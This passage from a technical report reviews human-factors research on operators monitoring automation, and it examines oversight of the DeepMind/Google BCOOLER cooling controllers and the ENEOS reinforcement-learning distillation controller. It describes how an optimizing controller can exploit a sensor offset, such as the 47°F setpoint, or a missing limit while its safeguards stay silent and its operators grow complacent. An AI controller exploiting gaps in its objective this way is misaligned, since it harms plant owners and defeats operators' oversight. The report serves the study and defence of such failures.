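In that experiment each participant did both jobs, so practice at one could affect the other. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, repeated it with 18 students in three separate groups. This time the students in control were faster and more accurate, and their overall advantage was about five times as large as before. In a second set of sessions, students who had controlled the cursor for three days became better at watching than students who had only watched. Students who watched first and then took control had only a slight advantage, which was gone by their second day.

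This result supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand. Kessel and Wickens attribute the result to people's mental model of how a system responds, which seems to develop better when they control the system than when they only watch it. However, the evidence comes from a joystick task in which something changed about every 30 seconds.

By contrast, pilots in a more realistic task noticed failures sooner in a direction of movement that the autopilot was flying. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. They flew some directions by hand and left others to the autopilot. The only failures they missed were in a direction they were flying themselves.

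Gawron finds a plausible explanation in Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system helps people notice a fault if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Landing blind leaves little attention for this. The results therefore support regular manual practice more than making operators control a plant by hand all day.

### Automation that performs consistently

An operator who has seen a controller work well for months may stop checking it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports tests of this overtrust with 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

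The participants steered a simulated aircraft and kept its fuel tanks at the right level, while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. The software corrected most of these malfunctions. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem.

For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in each ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The software missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per period under both arrangements. Participants with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with the consistent software caught far fewer, and the difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. At the end, the researchers switched the software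 off without warning for 20 minutes. The participants who had used the consistent software improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

It made no significant difference whether the consistent software caught 14 malfunctions or only 9. Software that misses nearly half deserves little trust, so its consistency seems to have made people complacent more than its accuracy did. Each of these subgroups probably had only six people, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

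It is debatable whether the participants were complacent. The researchers had told them to focus on steering and fuel, so they were partly following instructions when they looked at the gauges less often. When monitoring was the only task, the participants in the 1993 paper detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the software behaved. They were evidently able to see the failures but missed some when they were attending to other tasks.

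This result is encouraging for a plant that can free someone from other duties to examine a controller for an hour. It doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because a gauge malfunctioned about every 37 seconds, which kept the participants busy. An optimizing controller may run for months with nothing for its operator to find.

### Slow faults

The faults so far were sudden. Gawron also describes a 1997 simulator study by Beringer and Harris, in which 24 pilots with between 290 and 10,000 hours of flying experience faced faults that developed at different speeds:

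| Fault | Time until the pilot recognised it or reacted |
|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft rapidly | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Aircraft's nose pitches down uncontrollably | 4 to 16 seconds |
| Autopilot changes the pitch by 0.2 degrees a second | 0.3 to 74 seconds |
| Instrument showing the aircraft's attitude slowly drifts | 13 to 263 seconds |

Pilots generally took longer to notice the slow faults, and their times varied widely. One pilot took more than four minutes to react to the drifting instrument.

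A fault that produces no movement can be harder to notice than a slow drift. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron reviews, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted by a quarter of a degree a second, and 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft. Without a warning light, they took about 16 seconds to detect a stopped autopilot and 7 seconds to detect a drifting one. A stopped autopilot presumably looks normal until the aircraft needs a correction, just as FirstEnergy's frozen alarm processor looked like one with no alarms to report.

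The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes another experiment that comes closer to objective drift. Eighteen people did the same three flight tasks, but software took over one task for ten minutes at a time and occasionally did it slightly badly. The steering target drifted slowly, or the software responded late to a gauge or switched off a fuel pump late. Afterwards, the participants reported from memory 50 percent of the lapses in steering, 40 percent of those in gauge monitoring and 25 percent of those in fuel management. They may have noticed other lapses and forgotten them.

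The late pumps are the most relevant case. No equipment had failed, and the software was still working, but slightly differently from how it should. People reported only a quarter of these lapses, even though they knew they were supposed to look for them.

Wickens and Kessel's theory of detection suggests why a much slower change might be harder still. They assumed that people compare what they see with a remembered idea of normal behaviour, and that this memory gradually absorbs any change that lasts. They were thinking of seconds, but something similar could happen over weeks. Suppose that $y$ is the average number of chiller starts a day in the invented plant of section 1, and $m$ is what the operator thinks of as normal. If $m$ keeps moving towards $y$, then

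$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{y-m}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time the operator takes to get used to a change. If $y$ rises steadily at a rate $r$, the difference that the operator senses levels off:

$$y-m\;\to\; r\tau.$$

If daily starts rise by 0.2 each week, as at that plant, an operator who takes about four weeks to get used to a change never senses more than 0.8 extra starts a day, however long the drift continues. That is well within the ordinary day-to-day variation, so the operator would probably never notice it. A figure recorded in the first week would stay fixed, unlike the operator's sense of what is normal.

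### Alarm displays under load

Alarms relieve people of some of this watching, but how well people handle them depends on both how fast they arrive and how the screen arranges them. Automation World reports that when 20 alarms arrived in ten minutes, the students at Louisiana State University performed about 40 percent better with alarms grouped by priority than with alarms listed by time. Operators often say they prefer the list by time, so their preferences may be a poor guide for designers.

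Buddaraju and colleagues also varied the display in their experiment with working operators, but most of the alarms were low priority. According to Chemical Processing, an operator who received 30 alarms in ten minutes saw fewer top-priority alarms than a student who received ten. Grouping alarms may therefore help only when many urgent ones arrive together.

Strobhar, whose research centre paid for these experiments, told the trade magazine Control Design that good operators with good displays might manage 20 to 25 alarms in ten minutes. Real floods can be much worse. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a test with simulated floods that averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, of which about 30 were different alarms and the rest were repeats. The alarms came from between 6 and 11 areas of the plant, and the trainers taught operators to work out which area needed attention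 before reading its individual alarms. This strategy makes sense for a flood, but operators who follow it will give no attention to an area with no alarms.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

Software can also advise the operator directly. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested such advice in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. All had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had an AI system that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do.

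The system looked for conflicts between measurements, such as a low nitrogen flow when the automatic control should have kept it high. It then predicted the next ten minutes and compared the available actions by their expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_j U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\varepsilon).$$

Here $a$ is an action, $h_j$ is a possible outcome, $\varepsilon$ is the set of current measurements, and $U$ is the value the designers gave each combination. For example, they put the cost of a tank explosion at about a million dollars. The recommendation was often a range, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning program then suggested an exact figure, which the system discarded if it fell outside the range.

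Participants with the AI system generally took their first corrective action sooner:

| Fault | Average time without AI | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control fails in heat recovery | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The difference for the temperature fault was not statistically significant, perhaps because this fault was harder. Participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while somebody repaired it.

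The faster reactions seem to have come with lower awareness of the plant. During each run, the researchers asked participants about the state of the plant and what would happen next, and those with the AI system scored lower. A questionnaire after each run found no difference in awareness. The abstract also reports a lower workload, but only frustration fell significantly on the workload questionnaire, and the combined score was about the same in both groups.

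*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same trial. The plant ended up in nearly the same condition with or without the AI system, so the quicker reactions did not clearly prevent worse outcomes. Eye tracking showed that participants with the system concentrated more on its suggestions than on the procedures. According to the abstract, awareness increased, but the detailed results show it was lower with AI.

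Overreliance may explain the lower awareness, but the evidence is mixed. Participants who more often acknowledged the AI's suggestions scored higher on awareness. This is only a correlation, and people who were paying attention may have pressed the acknowledgement button more.

A bigger limitation is that Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and counted departures from them as errors, so the results can't show whether participants would have noticed bad advice. An experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, published in 2000 and described by Gawron, gives some reason for concern. They gave each of 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing disturbances. One required the student to enter readings, and the other did everything automatically. Both gave the same advice, but the students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions.

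In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers what they need. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 answers from student tests, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know the system's strengths and weaknesses so that they could look where errors were likely. Plant operators might want the same, but somebody would first have to know the controller's weaknesses.

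### Students and professionals

Many of these participants were students in short sessions, a limitation that Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, and experienced crews might not do as badly. Results from the professionals in the alarm experiments suggest that experience helps. According to Chemical Processing, they did about as well as the students with ten alarms in ten minutes, but were about twice as fast with 20.

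Experience also helps with monitoring, but experienced people still miss many faults. Gawron cites a 1996 review in which participants caught 70 percent of engine faults when they monitored the engine themselves, but fewer than 40 percent when they relied on automation. Pilots caught fewer than 60 percent. The pilots who took minutes to notice a drifting instrument were not beginners either. Most of this evidence concerns pilots, though, and a control room crew has different equipment and more people to consult.

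Participants in laboratory experiments know that faults will occur, and the faults arrive every minute or so. This probably makes people look better at noticing faults than they are at a real plant, where an operator may have no particular reason to expect one on a given day.

On the other hand, experiments often allow only six or ten seconds for a response, while operators of a slowly drifting plant have weeks. Suppose that each shift has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing. After 60 shifts, or 20 days with three shifts a day, the chance that somebody has noticed is

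$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95.$$

Real shifts are not independent, because operators who see the same screens and share an explanation for an unusual reading may all dismiss it, as the Royal Majesty's officers did. Someone outside the crew, such as a visiting mechanic, might therefore improve the chance of noticing a fault more than another month of ordinary shifts would.

### Wrong objectives

None of these experiments tested whether people notice a wrong objective, where a controller works perfectly but neglects something its owner cares about. The participants looked for broken controls, faulty instruments or lapses in performance, and the researchers had usually told them what normal operation looked like. The results for slow faults make it plausible that people would find a wrong objective hard to notice, but they don't provide a detection rate.

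The formaldehyde simulator could test this directly. Its values $U$ are an objective in the sense of section 1, so researchers could leave out one cost, such as wear on a pump, and see whether participants question the advice. They would also need runs with the correct values, because otherwise a participant who distrusted everything would get a perfect score. Each run lasts only 15 to 18 minutes, which is too short to imitate a drift over months. To study slow drift, researchers could show experienced operators several months of plant records, some with a drifting objective and some with only a change in the weather, and ask what they would investigate.

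## Google's and DeepMind's cooling controllers

Google and its AI company DeepMind built two optimizing controllers for cooling plants and published accounts of how they worked. One took over the cooling in several Google data centres in 2018. The other ran the chiller plants of two commercial facilities in trials. Its engineers described the trials in 2022, including the mistakes and how they were found. Engineers found most of them with tools that a control room operator would not usually have.

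### From advice to direct control

At first, in 2016, the data-centre system's neural network only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to enter them. Google (2016) announced that this had reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes that figure as still the industry's best-known benchmark. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticized the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

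The operators learned some new practices from the recommendations but found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the closed-loop controller that resulted. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The software chose whichever combination within its safety limits had the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system then checked the choice against separate limits before carrying it out.

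Gamble and Gao report average savings of around 30 percent, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. They compared the plants with their own past performance rather than with a conventional controller running over the same period, so other improvements in those months could account for part of the gain.

Later use of the controller is harder to establish. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres in July 2022 and that Google had begun to offer cloud customers a similar service. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* do not mention the controller.

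Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells similar technology. Phaidra advertises autonomous cooling control at the drug company Merck's largest manufacturing site. GeekWire reports that the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data centre operator Applied Digital have worked with Phaidra to test and deploy a method for preventing heat spikes. Trane, DeepMind's partner in the trials at the two commercial facilities, also sells automatic building control, but it launched its product with software from another company, BrainBox AI (Trane, 2023). Trane Technologies has since made that product part of a system called AI Control.

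### How the commercial-building controller chose its settings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller adapted from the data-centre algorithm. Commercial buildings are harder to control than data centres because demand changes with the number of people inside and the plant has several chillers to coordinate.

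Such a plant normally follows a set of hand-written rules that decide which machines run and at what setpoints. These rules were the baseline controller in the trials. BCOOLER took over their decisions but left the lower-level loops that hold each setpoint in place. Every five minutes, it went through these steps, with about a minute to finish:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and which machines were running.
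2. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as chiller temperatures and the number of pumps, and left out any that broke a limit on the settings themselves.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements with limits would reach.
4. It removed the combinations that it predicted would break one of those 24 limits.
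5. It applied the cheapest combination that remained.

About one time in twenty, it instead tried a promising combination that it was less sure about, to gather more varied data.

The ten networks began with different random weights, so they disagreed most about situations for which they had little data. BCOOLER used the spread of their predictions as a safety margin. For a measurement $c$ with upper limit $u_c$, it kept a combination $a$ only if

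$$\mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u_c,$$

where $\mu_c(a)$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c(a)$ is their standard deviation. Of the combinations that passed, it chose the one with the lowest $\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)$, the same sum for power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C) and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Highest water temperature, °F | Power, kW |
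|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.4 | 500 ± 10 |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 520 ± 10 |
| C | 43.5 ± 0.2 | 550 ± 10 |
| D | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 515 ± 30 |

Candidate A has the lowest expected power, but its temperature could reach 45.2°F, so BCOOLER removes it. D has a lower expected power than B, but the networks' predictions for D vary more. With the margins added, D comes to 545 kW and B to 530 kW, so BCOOLER chooses B.

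BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on the data collected so far, so the plant had a slightly different controller each day. The objective and the limits stayed in a configuration file that engineers could read, which made BCOOLER easier to inspect than most learned controllers. Engineers would still have to work out for themselves what the file left out.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues call its algorithm similar to their own. The distinction matters little to operators, who in either case supervise software that predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the permitted one expected to use the least energy.

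### Savings at the two facilities

The two facilities were a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted about three months. The paper breaks down results from July to November 2021 by weather.

Weather and demand strongly affect a cooling plant's energy use, so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. Luo and colleagues instead alternated the two controllers daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller eventually ran on every day of the week. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant had spent in each set of conditions.

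BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the baseline at one facility and 13 percent less at the other. Rawat believes the lower figure is the university's. BCOOLER and the baseline stayed within the limits at comparable rates. Trane had tuned the baseline rules beforehand, so the savings compared with a typical plant might be larger.

The savings also grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues can't fully explain why. By then the networks had more data, the engineers had fixed software faults, and the weather had turned cooler. Cooler weather gave BCOOLER more room to optimize, because in hot weather the machines run close to full capacity and there are fewer options. The trials took place mostly in the milder part of the year, so they are weaker evidence of the savings over a whole summer.

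This is still better evidence than most published savings figures. Uptime Institute warns that those figures may not predict well what another site would save. Rawat describes the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

### Turning intentions into 83 limits

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to list all of BCOOLER's constraints, which came to 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements. A limit on actions might cap a chiller's temperature setpoint, and BCOOLER could guarantee it by never proposing a higher one. A limit on measurements might require the water to stay below 45°F, and BCOOLER could meet it only as reliably as it could predict the water temperature.

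Some limits were complicated. The upper limit on one water temperature was calculated from six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager, using nested maximums and minimums. The constants in some limits were in different units from the sensor they applied to.

The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. They had never needed such a list, because the old rules were fixed and left many settings unchanged throughout the historical data. If a pump has always run at a safe speed, nobody has to know which speeds are unsafe. An optimizer that evaluates 100,000 combinations every five minutes can choose settings outside that familiar range, so somebody then has to state the requirements that the old rules had met by default.

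Luo and colleagues used limits, and adjusted them by hand when the results looked wrong. They could have added penalties to the objective instead, as Guo and colleagues did in their simulated cooling plant, but Luo's team found it very hard to get people to put a number on how bad a small violation would be.

One limit prevented the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. This was a sensible protection against rapid cycling, but it would allow twelve starts a day, more than the eight in the invented plant of section 1. The engineers also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a stopped chiller might have to stay off for two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The learned part of BCOOLER therefore did not directly control chiller starts.

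### How the engineers found excessive limits

The agreed limits were often too strict, and sometimes they ruled out every action BCOOLER could take. For example, one rule might require a chiller setpoint of at least 44°F while another required water no warmer than 43°F. When no action was left, control returned automatically to the baseline rules. The engineers traced the failure to the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to fix them.

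The engineers found other excessive limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the baseline's. Several times, the baseline had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen but wasn't allowed to take. Since the baseline had been doing this without trouble, the limit was probably stricter than the managers intended, and the engineers relaxed it with Trane's help. At other times, both controllers were violating a limit, which also suggested that the limit was wrong.

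This comparison depends on how good the baseline is. If the old rules had been damaging a machine unnoticed, their record would have made the damage look acceptable.

### A model that ignored its own actions

The engineers found a different kind of error in the neural networks. Early versions predicted energy use accurately on average, but their predictions often did not depend on BCOOLER's actions, because most of the historical data was collected under the fixed rules.

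Suppose the old rules always ran two pumps. Power then varied only with the weather and the demand for cooling, so a model could predict it well without using the number of pumps. Such a model would make the same prediction if an engineer changed the input from two pumps to one. That could be acceptable for forecasting, but a controller uses the predictions to choose between actions, and this model would give it no basis for choosing the number of pumps.

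To detect the problem, the engineers took a real moment from the data, changed a single action and checked whether the prediction changed as it should. They worked out the expected changes from expert knowledge and past measurements. In mild weather, for instance, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kilowatts), but less than one when it needs 800 tons. The team eventually collected a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one score:

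$$S=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\overline{|\hat\Delta_r-\Delta_r|}}{n_r}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of relationships, $\hat\Delta_r$ is the change the model predicts, $\Delta_r$ is the expected change, the bar is an average over many moments, and $n_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. Lower scores are better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The paper doesn't make clear whether each day's retrained version also had to pass.

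The engineers improved the score by giving the networks only 50 of the 176 available measurements and by using separate groups of inputs for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes reduced average accuracy. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The engineers solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the baseline.

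*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy with the energy it saves. BCOOLER's early networks show that accuracy can be a poor guide to savings.

These tests check the process model ($f$ in section 1), not the objective. They compare predicted energy with actual energy, so they can't show whether energy is all that matters. Testing in simulation has the same limit. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated plant, built because a controller in a live facility can explore only cautiously. Its equations cover temperatures, flows and power, so an engineer could use them to discover that a model ignored the number of chillers, but not that a controller was wearing the chillers out.

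### The 47°F setpoint

One of BCOOLER's improvements came from a 2°F difference between two temperature sensors. Each chiller held its setpoint using a sensor at its outlet, but a second sensor, in the pipe that all the chillers fed, determined whether the water was within the 45°F limit. The outlet sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that measured 43°F in the pipe, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned from the data that it could set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F.

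Luo and colleagues present this as a success, and if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, it was. But the same readings would appear if the chiller's sensor was right and the pipe sensor read 2°F too low. The actual water temperature would then be different:

| Chiller setpoint | Pipe sensor shows | Actual, if the chiller sensor is wrong | Actual, if the pipe sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
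| 45°F | 43°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 47°F |

A chiller set to 45°F stays within the limit whichever sensor is wrong, but at 47°F the plant meets the limit only if the pipe sensor is right. BCOOLER removed this unplanned safety margin, and no one could tell from its data whether the plant needed it.

If the pipe sensor read too low, the display would still show 45°F and the energy bill would still fall. The automatic fallback would not activate, because violations were measured with the same sensor. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so people in the building might complain of humidity before anyone in the control room noticed a problem.

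The error could also grow slowly. If the pipe sensor's reading drifted a further 0.1°F below the true temperature each month, a controller working at the limit would let the water warm by the same amount. After 20 months the water would be 2°F too warm, while the sensor still read 45°F. The Royal Majesty's position error stayed hidden in the same way.

Strictly speaking, this is sensor drift, since the limit itself is what the managers wanted. Comparing the two sensors when only one chiller is running would reveal the disagreement, because both then measure nearly the same water and their readings should almost match. Luo and colleagues plotted such pairs of readings and found clear differences, including a jump when somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors. A technician with a reference thermometer could then find out which sensor was wrong, ideally before a controller can exploit the difference.

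### Why a missing limit can look like success

Every faulty limit that Luo and colleagues describe in detail was too strict or conflicted with another limit. They may not have left out any important limits, but their methods were much better at finding excessive limits than missing ones, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none were missing. This is an inference from their methods, and they don't discuss it.

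It follows from how optimization works. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the limits permit and $E(a)$ the energy that action $a$ uses. If an extra limit shrinks $A$ to a smaller set $B$, then

$$\min_{a\in B}E(a)\;\ge\;\min_{a\in A}E(a).$$

If the controller's predictions are accurate, an unnecessary limit can raise energy use but not lower it, and a missing limit can lower it but not raise it. Suppose the right limits would allow a 10 percent saving. Engineers would look for the reason if an unnecessary limit reduced the saving to 6 percent, but they would probably be pleased if a missing limit increased it to 12 percent. An unnecessary limit, unlike a missing one, can also leave the controller with no permitted action, which operators would notice.

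BCOOLER's objective may be an example, because it counted the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that blow air through the building. Warmer chilled water saves energy in the plant, but the fans may have to move more air to provide the same cooling. The limit on water temperature would restrict this effect, and there is no sign that it was large. However, the reported savings covered only the plant, so they could not have revealed it.

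Engineers could also use the baseline to look for missing limits by listing what the optimizing controller does that the baseline never did. The list would contain both the controller's best discoveries and its worst mistakes, so a person would have to judge each item. The facility managers could recognize a bad situation when they saw it, even though they couldn't write a complete list of them. Showing them a selection of the controller's most unusual situations every month might reveal missing limits that another meeting about limits would not. This would work less well for wear, which doesn't show in any single situation.

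Alternating the controllers daily could help operators notice wear. An engineer could compare BCOOLER's days with the baseline's on anything the plant records, including machine starts, fan speeds and the many measurements that BCOOLER did not use. Fouled pipes and recalibrated sensors change a plant over time, but they would affect both controllers about equally. A plant that kept running its baseline one day in ten would give up roughly a tenth of its savings.

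Even this design would miss some kinds of harm. If the optimizing controller wears out a compressor, the baseline controller has to use the same worn compressor the next day, so both would look equally inefficient. The number of compressor starts would still differ between the two controllers.

### Surprising strategies and the off switch

The baseline rules ran each facility by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator turned a switch. Control went back to the rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team and Trane could each turn BCOOLER off if they felt uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

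The data-centre system had similar protections. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence, switched automatically to a neutral state if it violated a safety limit, and made the transfer smoothly to avoid sudden changes. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then took over. (Section 8 describes the safeguards at the ENEOS chemical plant.)

Most of these protections respond to a broken limit, a technical failure or an uncertain prediction. An objective can leave something out without triggering any of them. A data centre manager could see how confident the software was in each change, but that confidence was about its predictions, and a controller can predict the wrong quantity very accurately. The remaining protection against an omission is a person who feels uneasy enough to intervene.

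Operators find it hard to act on unease when the software often does surprising things that turn out well. One of Google's operators, Dan Fuenffinger, told Gamble and Gao that it was "amazing" to see the system use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao says the engineers hadn't thought of some of its strategies, such as reducing the flow of water that carries heat away, when conventional practice was to increase it.

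During a tornado watch at a data centre in the American Midwest, the system changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. They looked more closely and concluded that it had done the right thing to save energy in those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). Because the system was built to minimize energy use, this showed only that it was working as designed. To test whether that was the right objective, the operators would have had to ask what else the settings affected, such as how much spare cooling the plant would have if the storm knocked out a chiller.

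Operators who repeatedly see odd decisions turn out well may also check less, as experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest. Google initially restricted its system to a narrow range of settings, for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The narrow range would have enforced some requirements that nobody had written down. Each time Google widened it, the operators would have had new reason to check closely, but months of good results would have made them less inclined to.

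## The AI controller at the ENEOS chemical plant

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller took over a job that people had been doing by hand, whereas the cooling controllers in section 7 replaced sets of automatic rules. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. In January 2022 its owner, JSR, let a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa run part of a distillation column in closed loop. The business became ENEOS Materials that April, and the controller was still running the column in 2026.

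Nearly everything known about the project comes from the companies involved. The 2026 account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, reports a talk by ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's customer conference. The magazine produced the article with Yokogawa's support. Japanese ministries also described the project, but one of them was subsidizing it. The academic papers on the algorithm test it on simulated plants, so the results at Yokkaichi have not been independently checked.

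### Two valves, every 15 minutes

The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. It gets its heat from steam and from other processes' waste heat, which saves energy but varies in supply. Rain or a change in air temperature can upset the balance. If the liquid level then swings, product quality can fall. Using plenty of steam keeps the level steady but costs money.

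Conventional methods, including advanced process control, had failed to automate the two valves that control this balance, so operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes, day and night. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of safety projects from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives an expected saving from automation of about 70 person-days of work a year. With eight-hour days, that is only about a minute per round of adjustments. But operators also had to think about the column each time, 96 times a day, and automation removed that routine check.

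### How the controller learned

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm in 2018. Its name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), describes its main features. "Dynamic policy programming" means that the software improves its policy in limited steps. In simplified form, each update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)},$$

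where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $Q$ is the estimated total future reward, and $\eta$ sets how far one update can move the policy. Suppose the policy is evenly split between opening a valve slightly and leaving it alone, and $\eta Q$ is 0.5 higher for opening it. The update raises the probability of opening it from 50 to 62 percent, so one misleading trial can't overturn the whole policy. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) develops a related method that also restrains policy changes.

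The "kernel" is a measure of similarity that the software uses to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones it has tried. "Factorial" means that it splits a decision into parts, such as one for each valve. With six valves and five possible moves for each, the software evaluates 30 separate moves instead of 15,625 combinations. Splitting the decision matters less for a column with two valves. FKDPP needs about 30 learning trials on a simulator to produce a control model, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president and published in Chemical Processing.

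These features make learning quicker and steadier, but they have no bearing on whether the reward is right.

### What is known about the reward

The companies have not published the reward formula. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and stresses the need to build knowledge of process control into it. The stated aims were a steady level, a product that met its specification, and as much use of waste heat as possible. A reward for these aims might look like this:

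$$r=-w_L\,|L-L^*|-w_Q\,q-w_S\,S.$$

In this invented formula, $L$ is the liquid level, $L^*$ is its target, $q$ is the amount of impurity in the product and $S$ is the steam used. The weights $w$ set the trade-offs between the controller's aims. If an engineer doubled $w_S$, the controller would allow twice as much deviation in level to save the same amount of steam. An operator would see the level and the steam flow, but not the weights.

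*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, contains the closest thing to a published objective for the controller. It follows guidelines, available from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, that distinguish users' needs from measurable requirements for a system's learned part. For this column, the measurable requirements were to keep the controller's output within a safe range, predict operating settings accurately, and keep energy efficiency above a certain level. Maintaining product quality is part of the system's stated purpose, but the summary has no measurable requirement for it and includes nothing about wear.

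The same document describes a different system, by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, that converts production and energy efficiency into a single amount of money. A manager can review the balance between the two by comparing a price in the formula with what the company actually pays, which is much easier than checking a weight on level deviations.

### What each stage could reveal

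The project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022. The engineers first built a simulated column from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained the controller on it. A simulator helps engineers find a bad balance between the listed aims, because they can change a weight and see what happens to the level and the steam. Like the simulated cooling plant in section 7, it can't show damage that its equations leave out, such as valve wear.

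Yokogawa (2022) lists the questions the team asked in the engineering review that followed. The team used past data to check whether the control was stable and what the controller did when problems occurred. They then gave it live readings and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training the controller.

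Asking for an explanation of a strange move could expose a wrong objective, because the move might make sense only if the objective left out something important. The energy test is less helpful, because the controller can also save steam by neglecting something important. Past data records how the column responded to the operators' moves, so it can't show where a long series of the controller's own moves would have led.

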